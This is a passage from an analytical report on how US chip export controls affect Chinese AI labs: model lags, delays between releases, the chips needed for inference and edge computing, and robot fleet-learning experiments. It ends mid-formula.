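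Other estimates for cybersecurity are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index, and The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks. The longer lag also appears outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a September 2026 finding that open models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for. The cybersecurity and furniture results both fit Epoch AI's warning about public benchmarks.

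The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task, so any single estimate of the lag is an average. Mozilla reports that K3 entered a leaderboard for building websites in first place. On expert-graded office work, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

#### Whether the lag has changed

In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can track how far open models lag over several years, because labs improve their scores until a test no longer separates good models from better ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. For the first era, they compared models on school maths problems, short programming exercises, trivia and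 multiple-choice questions. They used different tests for each later era and ran most of them themselves.

SemiAnalysis found that in each era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. This is the most optimistic result for open models, but it measures something different from the others. By the time an open model matches the first reasoning model, for example, American labs may have released two better ones. There are also only two halvings across the three eras, and both depend on which model SemiAnalysis chose as the start of each era. Cloutier and colleagues expect the gap to keep moving in cycles, widening when an American lab finds something new and narrowing as others copy it.

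The other measurements don't show the lag growing as the controls tightened. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about 7 points on its index. For early 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, so the increase is too small to mean much. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had fallen from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since July. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released in June when tested on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

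However, Epoch AI's early figure partly reflects the work of Meta, which made several of the leading open models in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the average lag for Chinese models since 2023, open or closed, is seven months. Raschka's estimate for Moonshot's latest models is two to three months, which suggests that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap, although some of the difference comes from the methods used.

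### Delays between major models

A few developers have had delays, according to the developers themselves or to outsiders. Some of these reports are much stronger evidence than others.

| Developer | Report | Observed or forecast | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips and returned to Nvidia's | Observed | Unnamed people |
| Tencent | A severe compute shortage had slowed training by August 2026 | Observed | A senior executive, in a company magazine |
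| Tencent | The next Hunyuan model may take longer | Forecast | The company's president, on an earnings call |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 did not come out in November 2026 as planned | Observed | Two unnamed people |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Forecast | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot | Six months between major models could become 12 or more | Forecast, if it loses all overseas compute | Unnamed people |

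DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024 and V3 seven months later, but V4 took about another 16 months. The failed attempt to use Huawei's chips may explain part of the wait. But DeepSeek was also redesigning the model to handle long inputs cheaply and still improving V3, so it is impossible to say how many months the chips added.

The best-documented case is Tencent's. In August 2026 Dowson Tong, who runs the company's cloud business, responded to criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI. He wrote that a severe shortage of compute across the company had held back model training and product development, according to 每经网's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026). His response came almost three months before the rule on remote access. He also said that Tencent had rebuilt its Hunyuan model several times, which presumably took time too.

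Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the company faced limits on both renting compute and building its own, that training would inevitably suffer, and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer in the short term (TMTPost, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, 2026). Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months in 2026 (Phoenix, *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间*, 2026), so even a few months' delay should be easy to see.

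Lau's statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous tip because a listed company takes a risk if it misleads investors. But it is still a forecast, and the company had been explaining its slow progress since the summer. Lau also said the American embargo would slow AI down but Chinese suppliers would catch up, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, according to two people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The model has about three trillion parameters. One of them said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new restrictions on compute could delay this until 2027.

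Z.ai has released a new version of GLM every two or three months since July 2025, including GLM-5.4 on November 23. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai's releases have not become less frequent, but its move to a larger model has slowed, which is roughly what a shortage of training compute should produce.

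Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, at six-month intervals. The forecast of 12 months or more assumes that it loses all its overseas compute. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) calculates that K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. It also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for developing K3. If that is right, Moonshot has more to lose from the November rule than a lab that trains mostly in China.

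A longer interval between releases would also lengthen the average lag. By the formula above, going from 6 months to 12 adds 3 months to the average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as the last one. Other developers' releases could fill part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the rule restricts all large Chinese labs' access to foreign data centres at the same time.

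Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, expects DeepSeek to cope better than Moonshot and Z.ai because it has concentrated on efficiency and already used Huawei chips for some of its training and inference. Alibaba has said it will train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). That model will be better evidence of the controls' effect than any of the forecasts. If Alibaba releases it on time and it performs well, Chinese labs have an alternative to Nvidia for training, but if it is late or weak, the predictions for Moonshot and Z.ai become more believable.

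### How much the controls explain

Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese labs would have released models without the controls. A lag that stays at four months is equally compatible with the controls having no effect and with the controls cancelling out gains Chinese labs would otherwise have made.

The lag model predicts that the higher price of Chinese chips alone would put Chinese labs about five months behind, which is more than the whole lag that Epoch AI and Mozilla measure. It isn't plausible that the labs have been delayed by the full five months, because without that delay they would have matched or passed American labs on a fraction of the spending. More likely, they have had only part of the delay so far, because they trained on Nvidia chips that they had stockpiled, rented or smuggled. In that case the past lag is a poor guide to what happens if the November rule works.

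#### Two restrictions in the same weeks

American companies made distillation harder at about the time the government restricted remote access to chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing both at once. Any slowdown in the coming months could come from either.

Z.ai meant to release GLM-5.5 in November. The rule took effect only on November 19, with 90 days' grace for data centres that already served Chinese customers, so it can hardly have delayed a model that should have been almost finished. One of the people who described the delay blamed it partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The delay to date probably owes more to those safeguards, or to an older shortage of chips, than to the November rule. The same person did link the further delay into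 2027 to the rule.

However, operators may have begun turning Chinese customers away before the 90 days were up. By late November, Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times. Prices would probably fall if Chinese companies were leaving the market, but a 7 percent drop over a few weeks could have many causes.

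Distillation accounts for only part of Chinese labs' progress, as Brookings also argues, so a long delay at several of these labs would suggest that a shortage of chips was the cause.

#### Finding a comparison group

An econometric study could estimate the November rule's effect by comparing how release intervals changed after November 19 for developers the rule affects heavily and for developers it barely affects. Moonshot would belong in the first group. Alibaba might belong in the second because it plans to train on Chinese chips, but The New York Times has reported that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. Most large Chinese labs have probably rented some foreign compute, so the second group would be almost empty.

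The two groups would also have to be equally exposed to the limits on distillation. Moonshot, one of the labs that Anthropic accused of distillation, also reportedly relied on chips in other countries, so labs that depend on one may well depend on the other. Most labs release a major model only once or twice a year, so there would not be enough intervals between releases to measure a change until at least the end of 2027.

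The French company Mistral, which is free to buy Nvidia's best chips, provides a looser comparison. It made two of the four releases on Lambert's list for 2023 and none of those listed for later years. Access to chips evidently isn't enough to keep a company near the front, and some Chinese labs would have fallen behind even without the controls.

#### Country and openness

The lag of open-weight models can be a misleading measure of how far China is behind. On December 3, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was at a level that closed models had reached 177 days earlier, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. American companies can buy any chip Nvidia sells, so a shortage caused by export controls can't explain Ergo's longer lag.

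OpenAI's releases in August 2025 separate the two factors better, because one company with the same access to chips released both an open model and a closed one. On August 5 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model, which scored 150.0. The 9.2-point gap is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI chose to train the open model with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120b and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 13 times as many.

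Alibaba published a version of its Qwen3-235B model less than two weeks before gpt-oss-120b came out. The Qwen model took almost exactly as much compute, 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and scored 145.8. That put the Chinese open model 5 points ahead, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

Chinese labs don't seem to hold back their best models the way American labs do. Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen3-Max private, but the model scored slightly lower, at 144.9, than the open Qwen3-235B, even though Epoch AI estimates that it took about three times as much compute. The best Chinese model is therefore often an open one, so the lag of Chinese open models is a fair measure of how far China trails. The lag of American open models mostly reflects what their developers are willing to publish.

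Advances at the frontier also lengthen other developers' lag, even if nothing has changed in China. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### Scarcity as a reason to publish weights

A chip shortage might even increase the number of open releases. A lab with a popular closed model has to serve every user on its own chips. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on theirs, including American companies with hardware the lab can't legally import. For example, Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing K3, but anyone with enough hardware could soon run the model themselves.

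Outside companies now do a lot of the work of running open models. Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers processed at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Mozilla reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese labs had built seven of them.

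Some labs use licence terms to earn money from open-weight releases. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with it once their revenue passes $20 million, and MiniMax has a similar condition. By contrast, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published models under the MIT licence, which lets others sell access without paying the developer. These labs have to benefit in other ways, such as through reputation or more developers building on their models.

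Chip scarcity probably didn't lead Chinese companies to start releasing open-weight models. Chinese open models overtook closed ones in 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the H800 to Chinese companies for most of the year. Scarcity may better explain which companies still publish their largest models. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, keeps Qwen3-Max closed and sells access, while Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no comparable cloud, publish their flagships. But small companies also need publicity more than Alibaba does, so the same pattern could arise without a chip shortage.

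If chip scarcity does encourage labs to release their models' weights, the open-weight lag is an unreliable measure of the controls' effect. Suppose tighter rules slowed all Chinese labs by two months but also led one to release the weights of a flagship model it would otherwise have kept closed. The best open-weight model could then be closer to the frontier than before, even though Chinese AI overall had slowed.

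## Whether deployment also depends on restricted chips

Anyone can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights, but running the models requires chips. Luong assumes that industry needs few restricted chips, and gives the example of quality inspection in a Guangdong factory, which needs only a small vision model on edge hardware. The assumption is plausible for that kind of task, but less so for an agent that works for hours using a model with trillions of parameters.

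### What inference needs from a chip

To generate each token of an answer, a chip has to read from memory both the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache. Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, a ChinaTalk article, that the cache grows with every token, so on long tasks a chip often runs short of memory before arithmetic capacity.

A simple model shows how much this matters. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 70 gigabytes. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 2.6 gigabytes more. Suppose an operator fills a server of eight chips with such conversations. To add one token to each of them, the chips have to read everything in their memory once, so

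tokens per second = conversations × memory speed ÷ memory used

| Server of eight chips | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory (gigabytes) | 768 | 640 |
| Conversations that fit | 266 | 217 |
| Tokens per second | 11,100 | 9,100 |
| Share of peak 8-bit arithmetic used | 66% | 8% |

The H20 comes out 22 percent faster than the H100, close to the 20 percent that Somala and IFP both cite, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. When a model is generating text, the H100's processors mostly wait for data. Somala puts their utilization at about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

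The H20 loses this advantage when conversations are short. At 1,000 tokens each, many more conversations fit in memory, and the H20 server reaches its arithmetic limit at about 17,000 tokens a second, while the H100 server would manage about 73,000. DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache shrinks it by more than 90 percent, which has much the same effect as shortening the conversation. Better software therefore raises an H20's output, but it raises a restricted chip's output more. Reading a long prompt also favours the H100, because a chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

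Older chips also stay useful longer for inference than for training. By Somala's figures, chips' arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years and their memory speed only 1.6-fold, so a chip one generation old might still deliver 60 to 70 percent of current inference performance. Inference also doesn't need thousands of chips in one place. Small, scattered clusters can serve separate users, even though they would be nearly useless for a large training run.

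### Inference as a part of training

IFP and Somala both wanted the United States to stop selling H20s to China, mainly because inference now helps developers train models by producing synthetic data and the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. IFP adds that reasoning models can use more inference to improve their answers after training. Somala also expects that more inference would let a lab run more automated AI researchers at once, though these would still need training compute for their experiments.

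The rule of thumb of two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it gives a rough idea of how much of reinforcement learning is really inference. If an H100 uses 10 percent of its peak speed for generation and 40 percent for training, the time for each is proportional to

generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20

training: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

Generation therefore takes 57 percent of the chip's time, and more if the developer discards some attempts. An H20 that generates 20 percent faster than an H100 but trains at 15 percent of its speed would need about 117 units of time for a job that takes the H100 35. It is 3.3 times slower on this job, compared with almost seven times slower in pre-training. A lab with both chips could do better by generating attempts on H20s and saving its H100s for the updates. This estimate is close to the best case for the H20, because labs generate attempts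 in large batches, and the chip's arithmetic speed would limit generation when attempts are short.

Somala also argues that efficiency could cancel out the hardware gap. If DeepSeek's R1 costs 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's o1, then China could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States with 1/15 of the hardware. This is unconvincing because the 27-fold ratio matches the two companies' list prices, which include OpenAI's profit margin, and because American companies can run R1 too.

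Inference and training overlap, which is a problem for Luong's division into two loops. A rule that limits arithmetic but not memory speed leaves developers with chips they can use for part of training. A shortage of inference chips forces a developer to choose between serving its users and training its next model.

### Serving a large model and inspecting parts

The number of chips a service needs is roughly

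chips = tokens per second needed ÷ tokens per second per chip

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to November 15, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. That is about 98 million tokens a second. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes 74 billion operations per token, so an H20 running it could process 4,000 tokens a second at peak 8-bit speed, or 1,000 at a quarter of peak. At the lower rate, a company would need about 98,000 H20s to serve the same traffic with such a model, or perhaps twice as many to cope with the busiest hours.

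China bought about 1.5 million H20s, so one popular model on one platform could occupy 7 to 13 percent of them. The real figure for V4.1-Flash is probably lower because it is a smaller model, operators can reuse the cache when an agent resends the same text, and many of the companies that serve it are outside China.

Total Chinese use is far larger, passing 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). TechNode attributes some of the growth to agents that repeatedly retrieve information, read it and call tools. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, that volume would take 5.8 million H20s, more than China has, so most of the tokens must come from smaller models or reused text.

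Memory also sets a minimum number of chips for deployment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, just storing a single copy takes 30 H20 chips.

Now take a production line that makes one part a second and photographs each part four times. Suppose the manufacturer uses a vision-language model with two billion parameters, which turns each photograph into about 1,000 tokens and answers in ten. Reading the photographs takes

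4 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 billion = 16 trillion operations a second

Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a hand-sized computer that robot makers often use, can do about 138 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, processing the photographs would take about half its time. Its memory is fast enough to generate the answers in most of the remaining time, so one Orin per production line is just enough. Many manufacturers would instead use a simpler image-recognition network, which would need perhaps 100 billion operations per photograph and could run on a chip that costs a few dozen dollars.

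Retraining also takes little compute. Fine-tuning the two-billion-parameter model on 100,000 new photographs would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than six hours on one H20. A good gaming card could do it in a similar time.

But inspection on all of China's production lines together would take a lot of computing. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives official counts that add up to about 65,000 smart factories. If each had ten such lines and ran its models in a data centre, they would need about 140,000 H20s, more than the DeepSeek traffic in the example requires. Inspection mostly escapes the controls because manufacturers can divide the work among small computers that need no licence, which nobody can do with K3.

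### Signs of a shortage

Alibaba has given the clearest public warning that chip rules could slow deployment. Its AI and cloud revenue rose 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). On November 19, three days after the bureau issued the rule on remote access, chief executive Eddie Wu told analysts that the rule would affect the next year's products and services and that cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). At the current scale, that would mean roughly $3 billion to $8 billion less revenue over a year than if growth stayed at 53 percent. Wu also said that Alibaba might have to lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (财新网).

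Wu expects growth to return to 50 percent or more in 2028, when production of Alibaba's own chips has increased. This suggests that Alibaba is short of chips rather than customers. Jacob Cooke, a consultant in Beijing, likewise told the Associated Press that Chinese companies still had a lot of "untapped demand" (Chan Ho-him, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). But export controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Wu said AI compute was scarce worldwide and especially tight in China at the time (ifeng, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力仍供不应求*, 2026).

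In the same week, Tencent told investors almost the opposite. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the rule had no impact on the cloud business because that business mainly runs inference, which Tencent can do on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Its president, Martin Lau, made the point particularly about smaller and more efficient models. Both companies could be right, since a company can have enough chips for its current users but too few to grow by half in a year. Tencent was describing its existing services, while Alibaba was forecasting how fast it could add capacity for outside customers.

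Some model developers have already had to limit their users. Moonshot paused new K3 subscriptions after demand neared its capacity within 48 hours, and many users found the model noticeably slower than the best American ones, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). DeepSeek's users began hitting limits on November 15, 财新网 reported. Some reached a daily quota in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the longest input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting some old conversations. Long inputs and conversations need the most cache, so a company short of memory would be expected to limit them. But DeepSeek made no announcement, and Yicai Global notes speculation that it was preparing to charge consumers.

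Prices are harder to interpret. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reported in October that the average price of Chinese models had risen from 6.8 yuan per million tokens in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). Dobler's *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr* (2026) converts the 2026 price to about €1.80. Typical foreign models released in 2026 cost almost nine times as much.

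Yet *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes Chinese developers cutting prices by as much as 99 percent over about the same period. Both can be true if the developers released larger, more expensive models while discounting others. Developers also have a commercial reason to raise prices, since *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that they want to earn a return on their investments. *The Price of Intelligence* also reports that some developers now charge different prices at peak and off-peak times, which is more telling because it makes sense only if they run short of capacity at peak times.

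Demand has grown faster than hardware. China's daily token use nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026. Xinhua reports official figures of 2,185 exaflops of AI compute at the end of June (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), about 37 percent more than the rough figure of 1,590 six months earlier. More efficient software and smaller models must have covered most of the difference. Service also got faster on average. The typical Chinese model produced 78 tokens a second in August, up from an average of 38 in 2025, though the foreign models in the comparison produced 113.

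### Idle data centres and Chinese chips

Some Chinese data centres have stood mostly idle, which is odd if chips for inference are so scarce. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, but data centres in these regions ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, according to a July 2025 report that Luong cites. By the end of June 2026, data centres nationwide were running at 71.4 percent of capacity.

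The two numbers cover different places and dates and may define utilisation differently, so they don't prove that the idle capacity has filled up. They do fit Somala's account of what happened after Chinese companies stockpiled chips in 2023. Many gave up developing their own large models and left behind clusters too small or scattered for training. Rising demand for inference gives these clusters a use. But an idle data centre may hold old chips or lack good software, and spare capacity in Gansu doesn't help much if a customer needs a model that fits only on newer hardware.

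Chinese-made chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in inference than in training. In early 2025, IFP put Huawei's 910C at about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance. Alibaba's model service already runs inference on Chinese chips, according to 信報's *阿里巴巴料明年雲業務收入增30%至45%*, and the company plans to mass-produce a new generation of its own chips in each of the next two years. Wei Sun of Counterpoint was more reserved and said Chinese chips could support some inference, EconoTimes reported.

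Losing access to Nvidia chips still affects deployment. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, one Chinese analyst said companies that had planned to run models on the H200 will have to revise their plans. Another called inference the H200's main strength. The newspaper has an incentive to play down the effect of American restrictions, so these remarks are stronger evidence than its assurances that Chinese chips can handle many inference tasks.

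### Whether small models can do the work

Agents are the hardest case for Luong because they use so many tokens. Luong answers with the argument for small models that Nvidia researchers make in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). The paper defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user's agents. In 2025, that meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

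They argue that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form for another program or choosing which tool to call. A company can fine-tune a small model for one such step in a few GPU-hours, and call a large model only when a step requires open conversation or difficult reasoning.

The researchers estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Most of this difference comes from size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. But the best Chinese models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion per token and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about a seventh or a fifteenth as much arithmetic. The memory savings are much larger, because an operator has to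 store all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the small model has.

The researchers also consider the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, because it understands language better in general. They reply that an agent uses only a small part of that ability. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, also makes small models the default, but keeps large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgment and the combining of long documents. Many of the most valuable tasks are in that group. If a large model does 10 percent of an agent's steps and a small one does the rest at a twentieth of the cost, then

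0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 20 = 0.145

The company would save more than 85 percent, but about 70 percent of what it still spends would go on the large model.

Companies may also need a large model to create the small one. The researchers suggest recording the calls an agent makes and using the records to fine-tune a small specialist model. If a large model handled those calls first, a company short of restricted chips would find it harder to start, even if running the agent became easier once the small model took over. Cheaper agents may also lead people to use more of them. The researchers say the shift to small models follows from these advantages, but accept that most agents still run on large ones.

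### Who makes edge hardware and whether it needs a licence

Nvidia supplies many of the computers inside robots and cars. Unitree, for example, has offered its robots with Nvidia's Jetson computers. Chinese companies compete with Nvidia at every level. Horizon Robotics and Huawei make chips for driving systems, and Rockchip makes cheap processors for cameras and other small devices.

None of the four products below reaches a TPP of 4,800, the limit for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The speeds come from the manufacturers. For Nvidia's products, they are the speeds for dense calculations, which are half the advertised speeds.

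| Product | Typical use | Speed at 8 bits (trillion operations a second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK3588 | Cameras, small devices | 6 | 48 |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | Robots, factory machines | 138 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor | Humanoid robots | 517 | 4,140 |
| Horizon Journey 6P | Cars | 560 | 4,480 |

Jetson Thor scores much higher than the H20, which had to stay below 2,400 because Nvidia sold it for data centres. It would be a poor replacement for one. Its memory runs at 273 gigabytes a second, about a fifteenth of the H20's speed. With a 7-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, that allows

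273 ÷ 7 = 39 tokens per second

for a single stream of text. This is enough for one robot to follow instructions, but a company couldn't run a popular chatbot on such computers.

The exemption may not last. A successor only 16 percent faster than Thor would reach the threshold of 4,800, and chips have been improving much faster than that. Unless the bureau raises the threshold, Nvidia will have to limit the performance of the next robot computer it sells in China or apply for licences. Chinese robot makers could keep using the current version or buy from a Chinese supplier, so the effect would depend on how large a model their robots need.

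Edge hardware can come under the controls in two other ways. American suppliers need a licence to sell almost anything to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, since 2019. A Chinese company that designs its own driving chip may also find it hard to get the chip made by a foreign foundry, even if the chip is legal to export. The foundry would have to show that the chip is not a restricted data-centre chip, which the November rule made harder.

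### Which kinds of deployment the controls affect

The controls most affect services that run large models in data centres for many users, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that work through long documents. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot can provide all of these, but a shortage of fast memory and capable chips limits how many customers they can serve, how long the inputs can be and how quickly they can expand.

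The controls barely affect small models in cameras, sorting machines or simple robots. Chinese manufacturers can buy the hardware for these at home, and the models would keep running if H20 or H200 sales were interrupted. More than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual sales above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI in some form, according to official figures from Xinhua, but this doesn't show how many use language models or how much they rely on them.

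Many industrial uses fall between these two groups. A car runs its driving model on its own chip, but the manufacturer trains that model in a data centre, often on video from many vehicles. A robot may use a small on-board model for movement and call a larger one to plan a task. A factory that inspects parts with a cheap camera may also use an agent to rewrite its production schedule or find the cause of a fault. In each case the machine can keep working without restricted chips, but planning or further training may be delayed until those chips are available.

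## Whether data from deployment makes models better

Several robot experiments published in 2026 show that data from robots at work can make the model controlling them much more reliable at the same tasks. Evidence that the gains spread to other tasks comes mostly from simulation, and hardly any evidence comes from ordinary factories. This is a problem for Luong's argument, because a national advantage would have to come from thousands of factories, with gains that reach more than one production line at a time.

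### From a photograph to a better model

In the earlier example, a production line makes one part a second, and its camera takes four photographs of each part, or about 345,600 a day. Suppose one part in a thousand is defective and the inspection model catches 95 percent of the defects.

To improve the model, the manufacturer first has to keep the photographs, which a small computer beside the line might otherwise delete as soon as the model has judged the part. Nearly all of them show good parts that the model already recognises, so training on them would add little. The most useful photographs show the roughly four defective parts a day that the model missed.

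When an inspection model passes a defective part, nobody knows until a later test or a customer finds the fault, and then someone has to match the part to its photographs. False alarms are easier to label, since a worker can check the parts that the model rejects. But if a manufacturer retrains the model only on false alarms, it may reject fewer good parts and still miss the same defects.

The manufacturer then retrains the model and checks that it hasn't become worse at something it used to do well. If the new version passes, other production lines can use it, though a different camera, product or lighting may cancel the improvement. If those lines belong to another company, the manufacturer also has to decide whether to help a possible competitor.

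As a model improves, it also produces fewer of the examples it learns most from, which are its mistakes. Once it catches 99 percent of the defects on the production line, it misses fewer than one a day. The manufacturer would need about five such lines to keep collecting missed defects at the old rate.

Some software collects training labels from ordinary use at almost no extra cost. Cursor, an American coding tool, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer either accepts or ignores. In September 2025 the company reported that it could release a version of this model and collect the data for the next training step in about two hours. One new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. This is a complete deployment-and-data loop in commercial use, though acceptance is only a rough measure of code quality. Factories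 seldom get such quick and cheap feedback on each decision.

### Robots that learn from their own work

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, reports the largest robot experiment of this kind. The researchers used up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories.

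The researchers started from π0, a general robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They improved it in stages that needed less and less human control.

| Training stage | What people supplied | Average success on the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Every movement | 36.3% |
| Learning from corrections | Movements when a robot went wrong | 81.0% |
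| Learning from the fleet's own work | A mark for success or failure, and a reset after each attempt | 97.3% |

The researchers tested each version 120 times per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. On average, the final models did 16.7 percentage points better than people operating the same robots by remote control.

In the last stage, the training software used failures to select which successes to copy. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the failure. It then searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet and trained the model more heavily on what those robots had done.

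For phone packing with 16 robots, the starting model succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Training with data selected this way raised the success rate to 86.7 percent, but training on randomly chosen successful attempts lowered it to 64.2 percent. So even correctly labelled data from the right task can make a model worse.

The results also depended on the size of the fleet. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, so more robots meant more data. With eight robots, the model became worse than the starting version at both stool assembly and phone packing. With 16, it failed 16 of 120 phone-packing tests, and with 96, it failed two. Six times the data cut failures about eightfold, so returns weren't diminishing over that range, although this comparison relies on small numbers of failures.

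The 96-robot run took about seven hours and roughly 660 robot-hours. It needed staff throughout, and the robots stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. Operators might have less to do on a working production line, since the next phone and box arrive automatically and a later check could record whether the packing succeeded. The results show that the improvement carries over to another robot of the same model, but they don't show whether it would carry over to another factory, because all the robots worked at one site.

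An earlier AgiBot experiment, *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 16 robots to train a single model on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, making fruit juice and brewing tea. The method also learned from failed attempts, by estimating how likely each action was to lead to success. The robots sent their data to the shared model, received the updated version and went back to work, usually for only a few hours in total. The final model succeeded 95 percent of the time on average, with the largest gains on tasks lasting several minutes.

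These experiments are good evidence that the loop can work. But AgiBot took part in both, and because it sells robots, it has a commercial interest in the idea that more robots produce better software. The researchers also chose the tasks and could define success clearly. A robot in a shop or factory will meet problems that nobody has prepared it to recognise as failures.

### How quickly returns diminish

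Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 models on simulated robot tasks to measure how much additional demonstrations help. For a given task, failures fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

failure rate ∝ N^(−a)

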